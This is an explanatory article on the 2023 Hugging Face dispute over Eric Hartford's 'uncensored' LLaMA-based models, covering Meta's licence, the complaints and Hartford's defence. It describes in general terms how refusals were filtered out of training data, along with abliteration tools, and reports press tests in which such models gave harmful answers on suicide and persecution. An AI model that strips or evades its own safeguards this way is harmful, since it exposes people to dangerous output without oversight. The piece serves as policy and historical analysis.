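# The 2023 Hugging Face dispute over Eric Hartford's uncensored models

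## The models, the LLaMA licence and the site that hosted them

The 2023 Hugging Face dispute was an argument over whether Eric Hartford, a software engineer, could lawfully publish an altered version of a language model that Meta had built. It began in May 2023, when a user of Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of AI models, reported Hartford's WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as illegally distributed. In the thread that followed, titled *Legal issue(s)*, a supporter of Hartford accused the user of emailing him personal threats. A Hugging Face employee closed the thread, writing that the company was investigating the original report further, and the models stayed online.

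Hartford called his models uncensored because he had removed refusals and moralizing answers from their training data. A refusal is an answer that declines a request, usually on ethical or legal grounds. The models were also open-weight, meaning anyone could download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine what a model writes) and run them on their own machine. Three years later, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that models which never refuse had recently become more accessible and more popular.

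### Hartford and his four models

404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, which includes an interview with Hartford, describes him as a former Microsoft software engineer. In *The With Programming Language*, Hartford (2026) says he has worked in software engineering for 25 years and now calls himself an AI scientist. He was new to machine learning in 2023. On 20 March he resumed his blog, announcing that he was studying the subject and presenting a small text generator he had built by following a video lesson. His first uncensored model was on Hugging Face less than seven weeks later.

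That first model was WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, where 7B stands for roughly seven billion parameters. TheBloke (2023), in *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GGML*, began posting a conversion of it for home computers on 5 May 2023, so Hartford's original must have been available by about then. The 13-billion-parameter version followed on 9 May, going by the change history in Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (2023). (Hartford first posted under his own name. The same models later appeared under the account names Cognitive Computations and, as in QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, QuixiAI.)

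The vendor Featherless lists Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored in its catalogue with a date of 11 May (*Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored*, 2023). That is consistent with TheBloke's *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored-HF* (2023), a conversion that was online on 13 May. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, appeared on 22 May, according to the history in Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* (2023).

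Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models*, published on 15 May, lists all four. The 30B files appeared a week later, so he either announced the largest model early or added it to the list afterwards. The link labelled 30B leads to the 13B page.

### Where the refusals came from

All four models descend from LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers in early 2023. LLaMA is a base model, which means it continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to answer requests. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on example questions and answers, a step called fine-tuning. Xorbits' *wizardlm-v1.0*, an entry in a software library's catalogue, describes WizardLM as LLaMA fine-tuned with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder and more varied ones. The dataset Hartford worked from has "70k" in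 its name, presumably because it contains about 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

Writing that many answers by hand would be slow and expensive. Hartford explains that open-source developers typically got them from ChatGPT instead, by sending it the instructions through OpenAI's programming interface and saving the replies. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline certain requests, so some of the replies were refusals, and these went into the dataset with the useful answers.

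Fine-tuning then adjusts the base model's parameters until its output resembles the saved answers. It treats a refusal the same way as a recipe or a piece of code, as the target text for an instruction. A model trained on the whole set therefore learns when to refuse and how to phrase the refusal. In this way, OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT carried over into models that OpenAI did not help make.

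Hartford gives an odd example from the WizardLM data. The instruction is a spy puzzle. The task is to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success, without arousing the suspicion of any AI system. The saved answer is a refusal on the ground that espionage is illegal and unethical. A good answer would have pointed out that the list has only five quotations, too few for the message's thirteen letters. A model trained on this pair learns to refuse a word game because it contains the word "spy".

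Hartford removed refusals and what he regarded as biased answers from the WizardLM dataset, adapting a filtering script that others had written for Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative. He then trained LLaMA on the remaining data, following the WizardLM developers' procedure as closely as he could. The training took about a day on rented hardware.

He did not replace the answers he had removed. The new model's training data had no examples of compliance with the requests that ChatGPT had refused. It contained very few refusals, and the model generalised from the helpful answers that remained. Hartford told 404 Media that the information was already in the base model, and that he was only moving alignment (his word for a model's built-in limits and attitudes) and instruction tuning into "separate layers", so that whoever hosts a model can choose its limits. The model card, the page that describes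 a model on Hugging Face, has the same explanation. The 7B card from Cognitive Computations gives the aim as a WizardLM without built-in alignment, to which others can add alignment "of any sort". It also has a warning that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it.

The essay gives little evidence of how well the filter worked. Hartford aimed to remove as many refusals as he could but gives no count of them. His one test is a request for obscene insults. He prints ChatGPT's refusal in full but describes his own model only as "much more compliant". His account of how refusals get into a model doesn't depend on that test, though, because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the saved answers.

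### The terms Meta attached to LLaMA

*Don't Be Lazy* (Hummel and Talcott, 2023), an alert from a US law firm, quotes Meta as saying it released LLaMA under a noncommercial research licence and granted access case by case. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed each licensee to reproduce the software, distribute it and make derivative works from it, "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". A licensee could not transfer or sublicense these rights without Meta's written consent, and any attempt to do so ended the licence at once.

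Meta also barred commercial and production use of LLaMA, of anything derived from it and of any data it produced, along with military, surveillance and biometric uses. Licensees could not impose terms of their own that conflicted with Meta's. Anyone who passed on a copy or a derivative had to supply the text of the licence and a notice naming Meta as the copyright holder. (The 7B model card in its present form has no such notice, though the agreement leaves open where the notice should go.)

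Hartford knew roughly what the licence allowed. On 29 March 2023 he told his readers that they could use LLaMA only for "personal or academic purposes". Meta's wording is stricter, because it allows only research use and "personal" means that the licence belongs to the licensee alone.

It is unclear how these terms apply to a fine-tuned model on a public website. Meta granted a right to distribute derivative works, so a licensee who shared a fine-tuned LLaMA for research, free of charge and with the notice attached, could argue that the licence allowed it. But the licensee could not pass the licence on. A stranger who downloaded the file would still need Meta's permission, which an ordinary public download page doesn't check for. The definitions also leave a gap, since the agreement covers programs, algorithms and code but never mentions weights or parameters.

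It is unclear whether Hartford himself was a licensee. He made the 7B model from a copy of LLaMA that another account had posted on Hugging Face, and he doesn't say in the essay whether he had applied to Meta. Under the agreement, using the software counts as accepting the terms.

Meta dropped the research-only condition with the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023. The new terms allowed commercial use, but any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other companies' language models (Fortune, 2023). The change came two months after the dispute over Hartford's models, which were built on the original LLaMA, so it did not affect that dispute.

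### Full weights and delta weights

Many developers who fine-tuned LLaMA in early 2023 looked for a way to share their work without giving away Meta's. Full weights are the complete set of a model's parameters, and they work as downloaded. Delta weights are only the differences between the fine-tuned model and its base:

delta = fine-tuned value − base value, for every parameter.

If fine-tuning moves one LLaMA parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, a developer who publishes full weights posts 0.53, while one who publishes a delta posts only the difference, 0.03. Anyone who has LLaMA can add 0.03 to the original 0.50 and recover 0.53, but someone without it can't work out the new value, because 0.03 could also be the change from −1.20 to −1.17. The same is true of all seven billion parameters, so the file is useless without a separate copy of the base model.

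A delta has one number for every parameter, so at the same precision it is as large as the model. The weights of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored*, for example, fill a single file of 13.5 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. Someone who wants to know whether a file contains a delta or a full model has to look at the numbers or try to run it.

Deltas were attractive because they left Meta in charge of access. A delta was useless without LLaMA, which a downloader in principle had to get by applying to Meta and accepting its terms. The WizardLM developers' public code included a script for weight differences, and Hartford names that script among the files he fetched. In his March post, he had already described Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuned model, as a set of weights that users apply to LLaMA.

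Still, posting deltas was a custom among developers, and Meta's agreement did not mention them. A delta is itself calculated from LLaMA, so a strict reader might call it a derivative work as well. The custom also became less useful once full copies of LLaMA, like the one Hartford used, were on Hugging Face, because anyone could then combine a delta with the base model without dealing with Meta. By May 2023, posting a delta probably did little more than let a developer say that he had not distributed Meta's parameters himself.

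### How Hugging Face worked in 2023

Anyone with a Hugging Face account could upload a model. Each upload got its own page, called a repository, with the files, a dated history of changes, a model card and a community tab for public discussions. Copies spread quickly. 4bit's *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GPTQ* (2023), a compressed version of Hartford's 7B model, went up on 7 May with a note thanking TheBloke, whose own conversion had gone up two days earlier.

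Uploaders filled in the licence label themselves, and it could be wrong. 4bit's copy is labelled Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, even though the model descends from one whose owner had forbidden such use.

Complaints about a model also went to its community tab. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), a logged-in user could flag a model and write an explanation, and the flag opened a conversation there. The company asked owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports and wanted developers to answer publicly. Moderators could close a discussion that turned hateful or abusive.

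If the community flagged a model as high risk, staff would consider several measures:

- making it less visible in the site's trending list and feeds
- asking for gating, which means that users must request access or accept terms before they can download
- asking for the model to be made private
- disabling access to it.

The newsletter is mostly about harmful content, and it has no separate procedure for a complaint that a model breaks somebody else's licence.

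Legal complaints went through the same public channel. Hugging Face's current documentation page, *Moderation*, lets a user who reports a repository choose between an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other". The 2023 thread about Hartford's model has "Legal issue(s)" in its title, so some version of that menu probably existed already. A report about a model opens a public discussion, whereas reports about individual comments go to the company's moderators. The complaint about the 7B model therefore appeared on the model's own page, where the people most likely to be using it could see it and reply.

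## The complaints of May 2023 and the replies to them

The user who opened the Hugging Face thread complained in three sentences that the model was based on Meta's intellectual property, that the files were "not differential weights" (another name for delta weights), and that nobody could legally distribute them "like this". The complaint dates from 8 May 2023 at the latest, since Hugging Face numbers the discussions on a model's page in order and a higher-numbered thread, the fan message *You're doing gods work son* (2023), bears that date. Hartford's files had probably been online for only a few days by then.

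### The case against the files

The complainant did not explain the reasoning, but presumably it was that Meta wanted to approve each user of LLaMA, and publishing full weights let people skip that step. Anyone who found Hartford's page could download a working model derived from LLaMA without applying to Meta or learning of its terms. The page also listed the licence as Apache 2.0 at the time, which wrongly indicated that commercial use was allowed.

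This argument is incomplete because Meta let licensees share derivative works for research. But only licensees could use that defence, and a public page with an Apache label did not limit the release to research.

The complaint was also narrow. It contained nothing about refusals, ethics or danger, and the words "like this" suggest that its author would have accepted deltas.

### Hartford's reply

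Hartford conceded the facts but disputed the legal claim. He wrote that if Meta took issue with the model, it "would be filing DMCA takedowns". The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is a US law that lets a copyright owner send a website a notice demanding that it remove infringing material. A site that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection against lawsuits over what its users upload.

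He added that he had meant to post deltas all along, "out of respect, not legal obligation". After checking the files, he found that the complainant was right about them. He promised to convert the model to a delta that day and thanked the complainant for telling him.

He does not seem to have done it. Hugging Face's file listings show the last change to each file. The earliest listing from Cognitive Computations, the account that later held the repository, belongs to a proposed edit that came before the complaint. In it, the weights are a single file whose last change is an upload labelled "model". The account's listings for 11 May and from roughly a year later show the same file and label, which means that nobody replaced the file.

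The repository's log also suggests that Hartford did not post a delta there. After the upload, *Commit History* lists only edits to the model card and one "cleanup", which apparently deleted files left over from training. He could have posted a delta somewhere else, but there is no sign of one.

Hartford's reason for leaving the files unchanged is unknown. One supporter told him in the thread that he was free to switch to a delta but that nobody should compel him to. Switching may also have seemed pointless to him, because other users' conversions were already in circulation and changing the original would not have removed them.

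### Would Meta have objected?

Meta had been filing takedown requests over LLaMA since March. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a 4chan forum member had posted the model's files for anyone to download. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users promptly put copies on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on Hugging Face itself, and Meta responded by requesting their removal.

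One of the requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), is public. In it, dated 20 March, a contractor called OpSec Online asked GitHub to remove the repository llama-dl and take action against the account holder. OpSec wrote that nobody could distribute LLaMA without Meta's "express written permission". The notice also covered the repository's forks, which are copies made by other users, because OpSec claimed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

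Hugging Face's management knew about Meta's takedown requests. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the chief executive, publicly posted a notice about one of them and cautioned users against uploading LLaMA weights.

Hartford was right that Meta filed takedowns when it objected to something. But in early May it was much less clear that the absence of a takedown meant Meta had no objection. His model was a few days old, and Meta may not have known it existed. The notice to GitHub named LLaMA itself and did not mention fine-tuned versions, so it gives little idea of what Meta thought about those. It also reserved all of Meta's other rights, and a copyright owner does not give permission just by not having complained yet.

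His argument became stronger over time. In July, the New York Times published an article about uncensored chatbots that named his model and quoted him at length (Thompson, *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, 2023). Meta could hardly have missed the model after that, yet no known notice from Meta names any of Hartford's models. Perhaps Meta had decided to tolerate fine-tuned versions while it pursued copies of the original, though it doesn't appear to have said so.

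### The charge of selective enforcement

Hartford's supporters were less conciliatory than he was. One called the complaint "clearly not a good faith report" and wrote that the site hosted dozens or even hundreds of other models built on LLaMA, none of which had drawn complaints. The commenter said the complainant had singled out Hartford's because they disliked the idea of a model without refusals.

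The first half of the charge is plausible. The commenter gave no list, but 4bit's copy of Hartford's own model has no open or closed discussions in its community tab. Another repository, *llama 7b*, has the full weights of Meta's base model, with a request on its page that people use them only if Meta has already granted them access. That repository may be more recent than the dispute, but Hartford had taken his LLaMA from a different user's page on Hugging Face, so at least one full copy was on the site before he posted anything.

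A later thread gives some support to the suspicion about motive too. After Meta released Llama 2, the complainant used the same account to open a thread titled *Bigoted dataset* on another developer's model. They objected that the training data left out minorities as well as refusals, and that training bigoted models broke Llama 2's terms. They were plainly objecting to content and used the licence to do it. They may have been doing the same in May, though they did not say so.

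Hartford's filter probably removed some answers about minorities, whatever he intended, because it deleted every answer containing "respectful". The programmer Willison compared the WizardLM data before and after filtering in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*. The script had removed 15,026 of 70,000 pairs, about a fifth, by dropping any that contained a phrase on a long list, such as "I'm sorry," or "respectful". It was crude enough to discard a harmless exchange in which the model apologised because the user had forgotten to supply a text. None of the phrases Willison quotes names a minority, but they are only part of the list.

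This has little bearing on whether the complaint was correct. A person can dislike a model and still be right about its licence, and a user who reports one file has no duty to report the rest. Hartford himself had confirmed that the files were full weights. The charge has more force when applied to Hugging Face. If the company had removed his model because it contained LLaMA's full weights, it would have needed a reason to leave up all the other models that contained them.

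### Whether anyone can own the weights

Some commenters went further and denied that Meta had any rights to enforce. One wrote that Meta had "no plausible copyright claim" over LLaMA. The commenter argued that LLaMA was just a transformer (the standard design for language models), which they credited to DeepMind, and that Meta had trained it on pirated books.

This is a weak version of the argument. Meta was claiming the particular parameters it had spent money to produce, not the transformer design, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The point about books is more serious, and Vice lists books among LLaMA's training data. But if Meta did copy books unlawfully, their authors and publishers have the clearest grievance. It is not obvious that the copying would entitle Hartford or anybody else to distribute the resulting model.

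A better reason for doubt is that a training program calculates a model's parameters, while copyright traditionally protects what a human author creates. Meta could answer that its staff chose the data, the design and the training procedure. The law on this was unsettled in May 2023.

Another commenter, who disclaimed being a lawyer, set out the assumptions on which the question turns. The comment was about whether three newer models (RedPajama, MPT and OpenLLaMA) were free of Meta's claims, and it listed three conditions:

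- models are subject to copyright
- a fine-tuned model is a derivative of its base model
- a model is not a derivative of the data used to train it.

The commenter personally rejected the first assumption but thought it sensible for anyone choosing a licence to work from all three. Under those assumptions, the newer models were independent of LLaMA because their developers had trained them from scratch.

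The same assumptions favour the complainant in the case of Hartford's model. If LLaMA is subject to copyright and a fine-tuned version is a derivative of it, Hartford needed Meta's permission. Without the first assumption, Meta would have had no basis for a DMCA notice, which is a copyright claim, and could have relied only on the licence as a contract. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so unless Hartford had applied for access, Meta would have had to rely on the licence's clause that treats use as acceptance. Dropping the third assumption would cause problems for both Meta and Hartford, since LLaMA would then be a derivative of the books and web pages in its training data, and Hartford's model would be a derivative of ChatGPT's answers as well.

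Hartford made none of these arguments in the thread. He said only that he had no legal obligation to post deltas, and did not explain why.

### Threats, insults and the claim about Microsoft

The accusations about personal conduct are separate from the licence dispute, and the evidence for them is much weaker. The supporter who raised selective enforcement also wrote that the complainant had emailed Hartford "unprovoked, personal threats", and cited "the other thread" as proof. Neither the emails nor a copy of that thread has surfaced. Hartford's replies in the legal thread do not mention threats. The Hugging Face employee who closed the discussion referred to personal attacks and to "escalations outside of this thread", but did not say who was responsible for them.

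A post on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home, made a broader allegation. Only its title survives, at the top of a list of the forum's posts in LLM Finetuning's */r/LocalLLaMA Yearly*. According to the title, a Hugging Face user was threatening and harassing Hartford and trying to get his model removed and him fired from Microsoft. The title ended with an appeal for support. It also named the complainant's account, which presumably sent some readers to the thread to take Hartford's side. Without the text of the post, it is impossible to tell what evidence, if any, its author had.

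The part about Microsoft is hard to reconcile with a July 2023 report in the New York Times. Thompson wrote there that Hartford began working on the model "after Microsoft laid him off last year", which would mean 2022. If that is right, Microsoft could not have fired him in May 2023. 404 Media also calls him a former Microsoft engineer but doesn't say when he left.

The Times report makes it unlikely that Hartford's job was in danger, but the complainant might still have tried to get him fired. An old profile, for instance, could have led someone to write to Microsoft without knowing that he had left. The Reddit poster may also have misunderstood or exaggerated, or the Times may have had the date wrong.

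The abuse of the complainant, by contrast, is visible on the page. One commenter called them a "no life moron" who defended big corporations, then remarked on their race. Another comment asked everyone to keep things civil but also described the complainant as irrational and "deeply unsettling".

The complainant later wrote in *Bigoted dataset* that they had received death threats the last time they complained, and that users of 4chan's politics board had threatened them. They did not say which complaint they meant, but it was probably the May dispute, because a critic in the same thread had just reminded them of an attempt to get a model "pulled". The critic claimed that LGBT users had supported the model at the time. The complainant replied that those posters were impersonators who had bragged about it on another 4chan board.

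The death threats rest on the complainant's word, much as the emails to Hartford rest on his supporter's. Both could easily be true.

### The parody threads

Hartford posted the 13B model on 9 May, and a much angrier-sounding demand, which reads as a joke, soon appeared in its community tab. Under the title *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a user threatened to call the "internet police" unless Hartford took the model down by the next day, saying it enabled people to commit "thought crimes". The people who replied joked along. One complained that the model had scratched their car and stolen apples from their yard. Another asked to appear in the screenshot when a journalist wrote the inevitable hit piece.

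Several other threads repeat the same joke. In the opening post of *Muh Ethical Issues!!!*, the poster threatens to call their father, who works at OpenAI, then writes "Jokes aside" and thanks the developer for resisting corporate censorship. In *I am like so super outraged*, a clairvoyant wife wakes her husband at three in the morning to warn him about the 13B model, and their baby's first words are a complaint about language models. *Ethical issues* is actually a thank-you note with a request for bigger models. The 13B page also had a thread called *This model killed my son and stole my car*.

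The complaint about the 7B model was at most a few days old when the 13B model appeared, so the jokes make sense as a reaction to it. They also make it easy to overestimate how many people wanted Hartford's models removed. "Ethical issues" is close to the wording of an option on Hugging Face's report form, so someone who read only the titles would mistake the jokes for several ethical complaints and at least one ultimatum.

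The three-sentence complaint about the 7B model is therefore the only documented objection from May 2023 that was clearly sincere, and it did not explicitly ask for a takedown. The claim that the complainant wanted the model removed comes from their opponents, in the Reddit title and the critic's later remark. The missing thread may have contained an explicit demand for removal.

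## Hartford's defence of uncensored models and the objections to it

Hartford published his main defence, the essay *Uncensored Models*, on 15 May 2023, at least a week after the licence complaint. He did not answer the complaint in it, or mention Meta's licence or his promise to post deltas. He says he wrote the essay because many people had asked how he made the models. In it he discusses whether models without refusals should exist, a question the complainant had not raised.

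Hartford begins with a large concession. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for a popular chatbot on the public web to resist dangerous questions, and he notes that refusals also protect the company running the service. He then gives four reasons for having other models as well:

- no single set of values is the correct one
- refusals block legitimate uses
- the owner of a computer should control what it does
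- developers need a model without built-in rules before they can add their own.

The concession is hard to reconcile with releasing open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can put the model on a public website, and Hartford cannot control whether they add refusals first.

### Whose values a model should have

Hartford's first argument is that ChatGPT reflects American popular culture and liberal, progressive politics, and that models trained on its answers inherit both. He thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group "deserve their model". He wants to achieve this through composable alignment, meaning rules that people can add to a model or swap for others.

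Part of Hartford's defence appeals to people who don't share his politics. He complains that outsiders cannot see why OpenAI made the choices it did. Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data, made a similar point to 404 Media, saying that the open datasets are bad but researchers can at least examine them, unlike OpenAI's.

Hartford's filter may not make a model more neutral. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Hartford could identify biased answers automatically, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. The filter's crude phrase matching gives some reason for this concern. A religious group that wanted its own model would get one with fewer disclaimers from Hartford, but would still have to add its religious beliefs itself.

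"Every interest group" includes some that most people would rather not help. Three weeks after the essay, Siegel (2023) warned in *‘RedPilled AI’* of language models as a new weapon for radicalisation on 4chan. Hartford could reply that the police should deal with crimes and that everyone else is entitled to the same software. That position is coherent, but he does not defend it in the essay, where all his examples are of respectable groups.

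### The uses that refusals block

Hartford's second argument is that cautious models won't help with some things people may lawfully do. A novelist may need a character who tortures and murders, and adults may want erotic role play. Someone may also be curious about how a bomb works, and Hartford says wanting to know that is completely different from building one.

There is decent evidence that commercial chatbots were too restrictive. In *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024), researchers reviewed the use policies of six major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They concluded that the policies fell short of United Nations standards on free expression, and that chatbots often censored topics their makers considered controversial. NPR later reported some professional uses for models without guardrails, such as cybersecurity research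 and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

However, removing a model's refusals helps someone planning a murder as well as a novelist, because the model cannot distinguish between them. NPR also found a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum member who recommended a guardrail-removal tool to someone planning scam calls. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes malicious use as increasing but adds that researchers have done little to understand these models. Nobody knows how many users are novelists and how many are scammers, because people run the models on their own machines, where no one else can count their requests.

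Hartford's examples also don't require a model that never refuses. A developer could train one that writes violent fiction but refuses to give working instructions for a bomb. Hartford's filter didn't distinguish between the two kinds of request, and he left that distinction for others to add.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford's third argument is about ownership. His toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants, so he sees no reason why a program on his own computer should argue with him. He ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter.

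This is a good argument for letting people use a model in private, but a much weaker one for letting them publish it, and the complaint in May was about publication. Hartford also didn't clearly own everything on his machine, since he had built the model on Meta's LLaMA.

The same problem came up more recently with Ajax, an AI model built by the YouTuber PewDiePie. In *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, Downing (2026) reports that PewDiePie said OpenAI had banned him twice over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. People can run Ajax at home without OpenAI's permission, but PewDiePie relied on OpenAI's service to build it.

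The comparison with knives and cars is also weak because governments regulate those goods. They license drivers and set safety standards for cars. Many countries restrict the sale of knives to children, and the United States requires most lighters to be child-resistant. Manufacturers and sellers have duties as well as users, but Hartford mentions only the users' responsibility. That responsibility is also harder to enforce when, as NPR notes, a model's developer cannot see what users ask it.

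Hartford would do better to compare models with information, which free societies regulate far less than cars. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that removes refusals from open-weight models, told NPR that AI is an information system like a search engine. But a search engine doesn't encourage its users, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, was more worried about the way some of these models do than about the facts they supply. 404 Media compared the models to downloadable blueprints for 3D-printed guns. That seems to me a closer comparison than a knife, because anyone can copy the file for free. The outlet observed that society has not settled what to do about those blueprints either.

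### Adding rules to a model without any

Hartford's fourth argument is technical. He writes that developers who want composable alignment must start from an instruction-tuned model with no alignment, because otherwise they have nothing to build on. He later told 404 Media that he did not oppose alignment but wanted service providers to control it, so that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood could each have an AI that suited them.

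Hartford overstates the need for an unaligned starting point. Developers can retrain a model that already refuses, or use a newer method called abliteration, which removes refusals by editing a finished model's parameters, though starting without refusals may well be easier.

A bigger difficulty is that the added rules are optional. Someone who runs a model at home is both the service provider and the user, so the person whose requests might call for a refusal also decides whether the model can refuse.

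Press tests in 2023 gave some idea of how the models behaved without added rules. In July, the New York Times found that WizardLM-Uncensored declined some dangerous requests but answered others that ChatGPT refused. Later that year, a 404 Media reporter asked ChatGPT about suicide, the persecution of Jews, and race and intelligence, and it refused all three questions. Dolphin, a later uncensored model of Hartford's, first answered the suicide question with a warning and a helpline number and objected to the persecution question, but it gave harmful answers to both when the reporter insisted. It rejected the racist premise of the question about race and intelligence. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored gave that premise some credence, and it answered the persecution question with suggestions aimed at undocumented immigrants.

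These few prompts can't show how often the models gave harmful answers, but they do show that removing refusals from the training data reduced the models' reluctance to answer without eliminating it. Under Hartford's *dolphin 25 mixtral 8x7b*, a user complained that the model would not help with something illegal. A reply, apparently by Hartford, attributed this to the base model, which still had its "opinions" even though the training data contained no refusals. It said the user needed a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation.

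Hartford defended his models to 404 Media by saying that the information was already in the base model. This is true, since deleting refusals adds no facts, but it makes the facts easier to get, which was the purpose of deleting them. Developers can also choose what a base model learns. NPR cites early research in which filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data made models less likely to give harmful information.

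### Whether anyone could stop it

After his four arguments, Hartford writes, "Even Google knows this is inevitable," and links to a leaked memo. In the memo, one Google employee argued that open-source developers were catching up with the company, which was hardly Google's official view. Hartford also told the New York Times that nobody could stop uncensored models. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the concern about such chatbots legitimate and asked what solution would suit a society that prizes free speech.

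As a prediction, Hartford's claim has held up well. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that Heretic could strip a model's guardrails in as little as a few minutes. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories on the site and found a growing number of uncensored models. There is now a commercial market too, and Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, described a Palo Alto startup that sells AI that "doesn't say no". The startup adapted its newest model from one the Chinese company Z.ai had released only a month earlier.

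Inevitability is a poor justification, though. If other people were going to release such models anyway, Hartford's release mattered less, but that doesn't make it right. The outcome also depended on companies continuing to publish capable open-weight models, and they could have stopped.

### GPT-4's rebuttal and the human critics

Two days after the essay, Hartford published a reply to it by OpenAI's GPT-4, under the title *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He said he had asked a chatbot because it was more likely to be civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery".

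He did not say whom he meant. The description doesn't fit the licence complaint, since he had thanked its author for it. He may have been thinking of the thread that has since disappeared, of private messages, or of arguments elsewhere. Opponents of such models also faced hostility. Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* mentions minor harassment from 4chan against people trying to block the models' use. It names no victims but is consistent with what the complainant later said about 4chan users.

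GPT-4 made five objections:

- people could use the models for harassment, misinformation or incitement
- extremist groups would get models along with everyone else
- a compliant answer may still be inaccurate or harmful
- AI affects society in ways a toaster does not, so it needs some form of accountability
- filtering a dataset cannot settle an ethical question.

Hartford then asked GPT-4 for a counter-rebuttal. It generated arguments for educating users, punishing misuse and protecting free speech, and pointed out that society lets people drive but sets rules and holds them accountable. The driving comparison helps Hartford's case less than it seems to, because drivers must get a licence first.

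Hartford found merit on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". GPT-4 had written arguments for whichever side he requested, so the exchange is not evidence of who was right. It does show that GPT-4 would produce arguments against the refusals OpenAI had built into it.

Hartford does not seem to have given a fuller account of the dispute. 404 Media's article does not mention it, and neither does the description of *The Eric Hartford Interview*, an episode of the podcast The Neil Fox Show. The description lists his opposition to "baked-in restrictions" among topics such as job automation and human survival.

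### Hartford's position since 2023

Hartford has kept to the same principles but has become more careful about licences. He announced his next project in *Dolphin*, where he said each model would follow its base model's licence, and this time he marked the planned LLaMA versions as non-commercial.

In November 2024 Hartford argued on his blog that OpenAI's terms of use bind only the person who accepts them, not anyone who later receives ChatGPT's answers. This was closer to a legal theory than anything he had written in the thread. Similar reasoning might have helped him against Meta's licence in 2023, though not against a copyright claim.

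Hartford has also set limits of his own. Later in May 2023 he released Samantha, a companion model, and told readers not to ask him to uncensor her because "she's my daughter". The remark was at least partly a joke. It is compatible with his view that a model's maker can choose its rules, but harder to reconcile with the view that a model should do whatever the computer's owner wants.

The model card for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* says that users decide the alignment by writing the system prompt. It also extends the old comparison to "a knife, gun, fire, car, or the internet". Guns are a risky addition because most countries control them tightly, but they suit the group's outlook. Hartford's group, now called Quixi AI, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values, a play on the American constitutional right to bear arms.

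Hartford made his clearest recent statement in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, in October 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US standards agency NIST, had said that security shortcomings and censorship in the Chinese company's models might endanger developers, consumers and national security. Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece and restated his belief in user freedom and composable alignment. He repeated the line about knives, lighters and cars almost word for word.

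In the same essay, Hartford gives advice that his critics might welcome. He tells developers of commercial applications to test any model for vulnerabilities and to add a guard model, a second model that screens both the user's requests and the first model's answers. This is a practical example of composable alignment, and it is consistent with his 2023 concession about public web services. He does not ask people running models at home to do the same. His blog posts of January and May 2026, which are about computer hardware and a programming language, do not discuss the subject.

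## Hugging Face's response and its handling of other disputed models

Hugging Face responded publicly to the complaint about the 7B model with a single message. A staff member who signed as Meg reminded users of the company's content guidelines and code of conduct, objected to "personal attacks and unprofessional behavior" in the discussion, and closed the thread. Meg added that staff were investigating the original report further.

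Closing the thread addressed only the participants' behaviour. Meg left open whether Hartford had the right to distribute the files, and did not mention whether the site accepted models without refusals, which was unnecessary because the complainant had not raised the issue. Still, a casual reader could mistake closing the complaint while the model stayed up for a ruling in Hartford's favour.

Hugging Face never posted the result of its investigation in the thread, and no other announcement is known. The company may have decided that Meta's licence allowed the release, decided that any objection had to come from Meta, or dropped the matter. The 7B model was still up more than a year later. The 13B model was still available to download in July 2026, though the Cognitive Computations page showed only 183 downloads in the previous month.

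### The licence label and the warning to users

Users kept posting in the thread after Meg closed it, and the later comments were more constructive. One user pointed out that the Apache 2.0 label was wrong and asked for "other", which the site uses for terms outside its standard list. Someone, apparently Hartford, replied with an apology and promised to fix it. On 11 May, Ezi (2023) proposed that one-line change in *update license*, and the repository has had the new label since.

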